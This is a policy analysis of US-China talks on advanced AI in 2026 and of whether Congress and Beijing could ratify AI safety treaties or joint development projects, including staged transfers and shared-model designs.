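American and Chinese teams led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks before Trump and Xi Jinping's Washington summit, China Daily reported on 21 September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The dialogue would meet again by November. The White House also announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other,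 but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

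Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

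No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government explained how it would work. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but that statement was in writing. Either leader could now interpret "major" as he liked. Trump probably would not have to report an unwritten military understanding to Congress.

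The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the round took place.

So far the dialogue has dealt with warnings, testing and human control, and neither government has proposed developing a model together. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced tighter limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and rented computing power. Bessent saw no contradiction, because he regarded the military understanding as separate from the race for better AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Since Trump sees AI as a race with one winner, he is unlikely to offer to share the lead.

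### Published plans for AI treaties and joint projects

Researchers and governments have proposed some agreements that would limit what AI developers may do and others that would have countries build AI together. Most of the proposed joint projects would exclude China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, ban some research and check compliance by tracking chips. The coalition would share information for inspections but would stop the development that a pooling deal is meant to carry out.

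To join the deal, a president would need a law applying its caps to private companies. Section 303 would probably also require a treaty or statute because the deal would affect military models. The easiest binding route would therefore be a statute, which would need 60 senators. The draft's supporters might prefer a treaty because it carries more weight, but that would need 67 senators and then the same statute.

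In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a **"CERN for AI"**, an AI laboratory built around European countries and trusted partners. It would run along similar lines to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states own together. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

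The United States has never been a member of CERN. In 1997 the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation signed an agreement to contribute $531 million in equipment and money to CERN's new collider. The United States took part without a treaty, relying on existing agency powers and yearly appropriations. A president could join a shared AI laboratory in the same way, though 218 representatives could cut the contribution. CERN's openness would be harder to copy, because the government now treats the most capable models as a security risk.

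**An "Intelsat for AGI".** In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, proposed that countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) through an organisation like INTELSAT, the satellite consortium. They argued that the United States and its allies would gain more this way than the United States could achieve alone. Congress had authorised the satellite system by statute before any agreement existed, and the 1964 agreements did not go to the Senate as treaties. Taking the same route for an AI consortium of allies would require 60 votes in the Senate to pass the statute. Those votes would probably be easier to win for a deal with allies than for one with China.

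**A single world project.** In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from developing it. Their plan is the closest to a frontier AI pooling deal, because a world monopoly could not work without China. It is also the hardest to approve. Congress would have to pass a law closing part of a large American industry, probably compensate some companies, and trust an organisation that a rival helped to run. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

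In September 2024 the Biden administration signed an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which sets general principles for governments' use of AI. Neither Biden nor Trump appears to have sent it to the Senate. That is a poor sign for more demanding treaties, though a narrower safety treaty might win over some senators who would oppose the convention's broad language on rights.

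### Safety rules and sharing in Congress

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI. All 17 were Democrats, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted testing standards, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous weapons and technical ways to check that both sides complied. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development, and compared the task to US-Soviet arms control talks.

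*Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, quotes the letter's warning that the United States and China would set a standard for the rest of the world. A group of House Democrats had asked for sustained talks with China five days earlier, according to IANS.

Seventeen senators are 50 fewer than the number needed to approve a treaty. Others who did not sign may agree, but the list shows that support for a formal agreement began on one side of the Senate. The signers asked for rules that both countries would follow in their own laboratories, so the list is not evidence of support for pooling. In the same week the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. A Democrat could easily support both demands, and so vote for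 a safety agreement but against a joint project.

Some Republicans also worry about AI but oppose cooperation with China. Josh Hawley of Missouri has backed strict federal testing of advanced models. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese partners, and to ban trade in AI technology between the two countries. A president could perhaps win Hawley's vote for safety rules, but his bill would outlaw a pooling deal.

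IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reported that the summit divided senators, who argued over trade, AI, religious freedom and Beijing's alleged repression of critics abroad. Opponents of an AI deal could ask for concessions on any of these subjects in a treaty debate, so the president might have to negotiate with Beijing about more than AI.

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a Californian elected as a Republican, introduced a House bill that would authorise talks on AI safety but forbid participants from sharing proprietary information. Presidents do not need permission to hold talks, so the ban would probably matter more than the authorisation. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

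The bill's sponsors come from different parties and support talking to China, but they still wanted to write into law that the talks should not transfer technology. The line between safety and sharing is difficult to apply. To compare tests of dangerous models, American officials might have to explain how a company's model had behaved, which the company could regard as proprietary. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know what a laboratory's chips were doing. Some methods for making a model follow instructions safely also make it more useful, so a rival would gain from learning them.

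A president could therefore face objections about sharing even if he negotiated only safety rules. He would have a good answer for test results and incident reports, since publishing them often does little to help a competitor, but a much weaker one for training methods.

### Why Beijing might discount the promise

In China, the constitution gives the power to approve treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval for political treaties and for agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, examines the text first, and the president ratifies it after the committee votes.

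The Communist Party controls the committee, so it would almost certainly approve a deal that Xi wanted. The leadership can also use the committee to delay a deal. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and sent it to the legislature, which has never ratified it.

China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement on the same day, 3 September 2016, but by different routes. The Standing Committee ratified it for China, while Barack Obama joined on his own authority. China has remained a member, while the United States has left, returned and left again. China was also one of the six powers that negotiated the Iran nuclear deal, so its officials saw at close hand how easily Trump left it. Trump's reversal over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 gave them another reason to doubt that the United States would keep a deal.

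If China thinks there is a 50% chance that the next president will cancel a deal in January 2029, any benefit due after that date is worth about half as much to it as one it receives earlier. China would then have reason to ask for chips and model weights at the start and offer its own contributions later, while American senators would want the opposite order.

Senators would also doubt China's promises. Xi could keep a deal more easily because he has no opposition party to satisfy, but China has no legislature or press that could expose his government if it cheated.

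### Designs that could help, and the objections to them

A president could ask Congress to authorise the project before negotiating it. Congress has done this for trade agreements. In a 2015 law, it set aims for the negotiators and promised to vote on their agreements without amendments or a filibuster, though that authority expired in 2021. Under a similar law for AI, the final agreement would need only a simple majority in the Senate, so the Democrats of 2027 could approve it without Republican votes. The law itself would first need 60 senators unless its sponsors attached it to a bill that had to pass.

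Congress has also authorised security cooperation with a rival in advance. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the president spend up to $400 million of defence money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. American officials then made agreements with Russia under that law, and the main one lasted until 2013. The president had to certify each year that Russia met certain conditions. In 2002 George W. Bush could not, and new projects stopped until Congress let him waive the conditions.

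The programme gave Congress a strong reason to cooperate because it removed weapons aimed at the United States, but a pooling deal would make the rival more capable. Before reading the agreement, members would also have to give up their right to amend it. They might accept this only if the law set such narrow limits that negotiators had little to offer. A later Congress might also not feel bound by a permission it had not voted for.

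Staged transfers would put the riskiest steps last. The partners could begin by exchanging incident reports and running shared safety tests, then rent each other computing time, and share model weights only after years of successful inspections. Officials could stop at any stage, and Congress could require a notice period before each stage. Staging the transfers would limit the damage from an early breach, but the temptation to cheat would grow as the project went on.

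Suppose a project has five stages, each worth 10 to each partner. At any stage, a partner can steal the shared work, which gains it an extra 25 but ends the project. A partner that steals at the first stage loses four later stages worth 40, so it has no reason to cheat. At the third stage it would lose only 20, so it would gain by cheating. The other partner can foresee this and will want to stop before the third stage. That leaves less to lose by cheating at the second stage, so the cooperation may never start. An open-ended project reduces this problem because it has no known last stage. But either government might think that AI was about to give one of them a decisive lead, which would have the same effect as a last stage.

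Review clauses would let the agreement expire unless both governments renewed it. They could help win votes, since senators may accept for five years terms they would refuse permanently, as they did with the limits on offensive missiles in 1972. But if Congress had to vote for renewal, 41 senators could end the project by refusing to close debate, and the partner would have reason to take what it could before then. If renewal were automatic unless Congress objected, a president could veto the objection, so the review would offer little protection.

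Congress could also make withdrawal harder by forbidding the president to leave without its consent or by agreeing to a payment for leaving early. This would make the American promise more credible to Beijing. But, as with the law on leaving NATO, a president hostile to the deal could stop cooperating without formally withdrawing, or dispute Congress's power to prevent him from leaving. Congress itself might refuse to appropriate the payment. The same clause would also keep the United States in the project if it began to suspect China of cheating, unless the text allowed it to leave after a breach, and the two governments would then argue about what counted as a breach.

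Another design would avoid handing over the weights. The partners could keep a shared model in a guarded data centre, perhaps in a third country, and divide the encryption keys so that neither could copy the weights without the other. Researchers from both countries could use the model there, and each government could end the other's access. Cancelling the project would then be more like suspending a sanctions waiver than like ending wartime nuclear cooperation, after which British scientists took their knowledge home from Los Alamos.

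This design would directly address the objection that sharing is irreversible, but it would depend on security that nobody has tested against two determined governments. An insider or a hacker might copy the weights, the host country might seize the building, and the engineers would still go home knowing how the model was trained. American companies would also have to trust the arrangement with their most valuable property. The president would still need Congress to pay for the site, and if it were abroad, he would probably need licences for its chips under the November 2026 rule.
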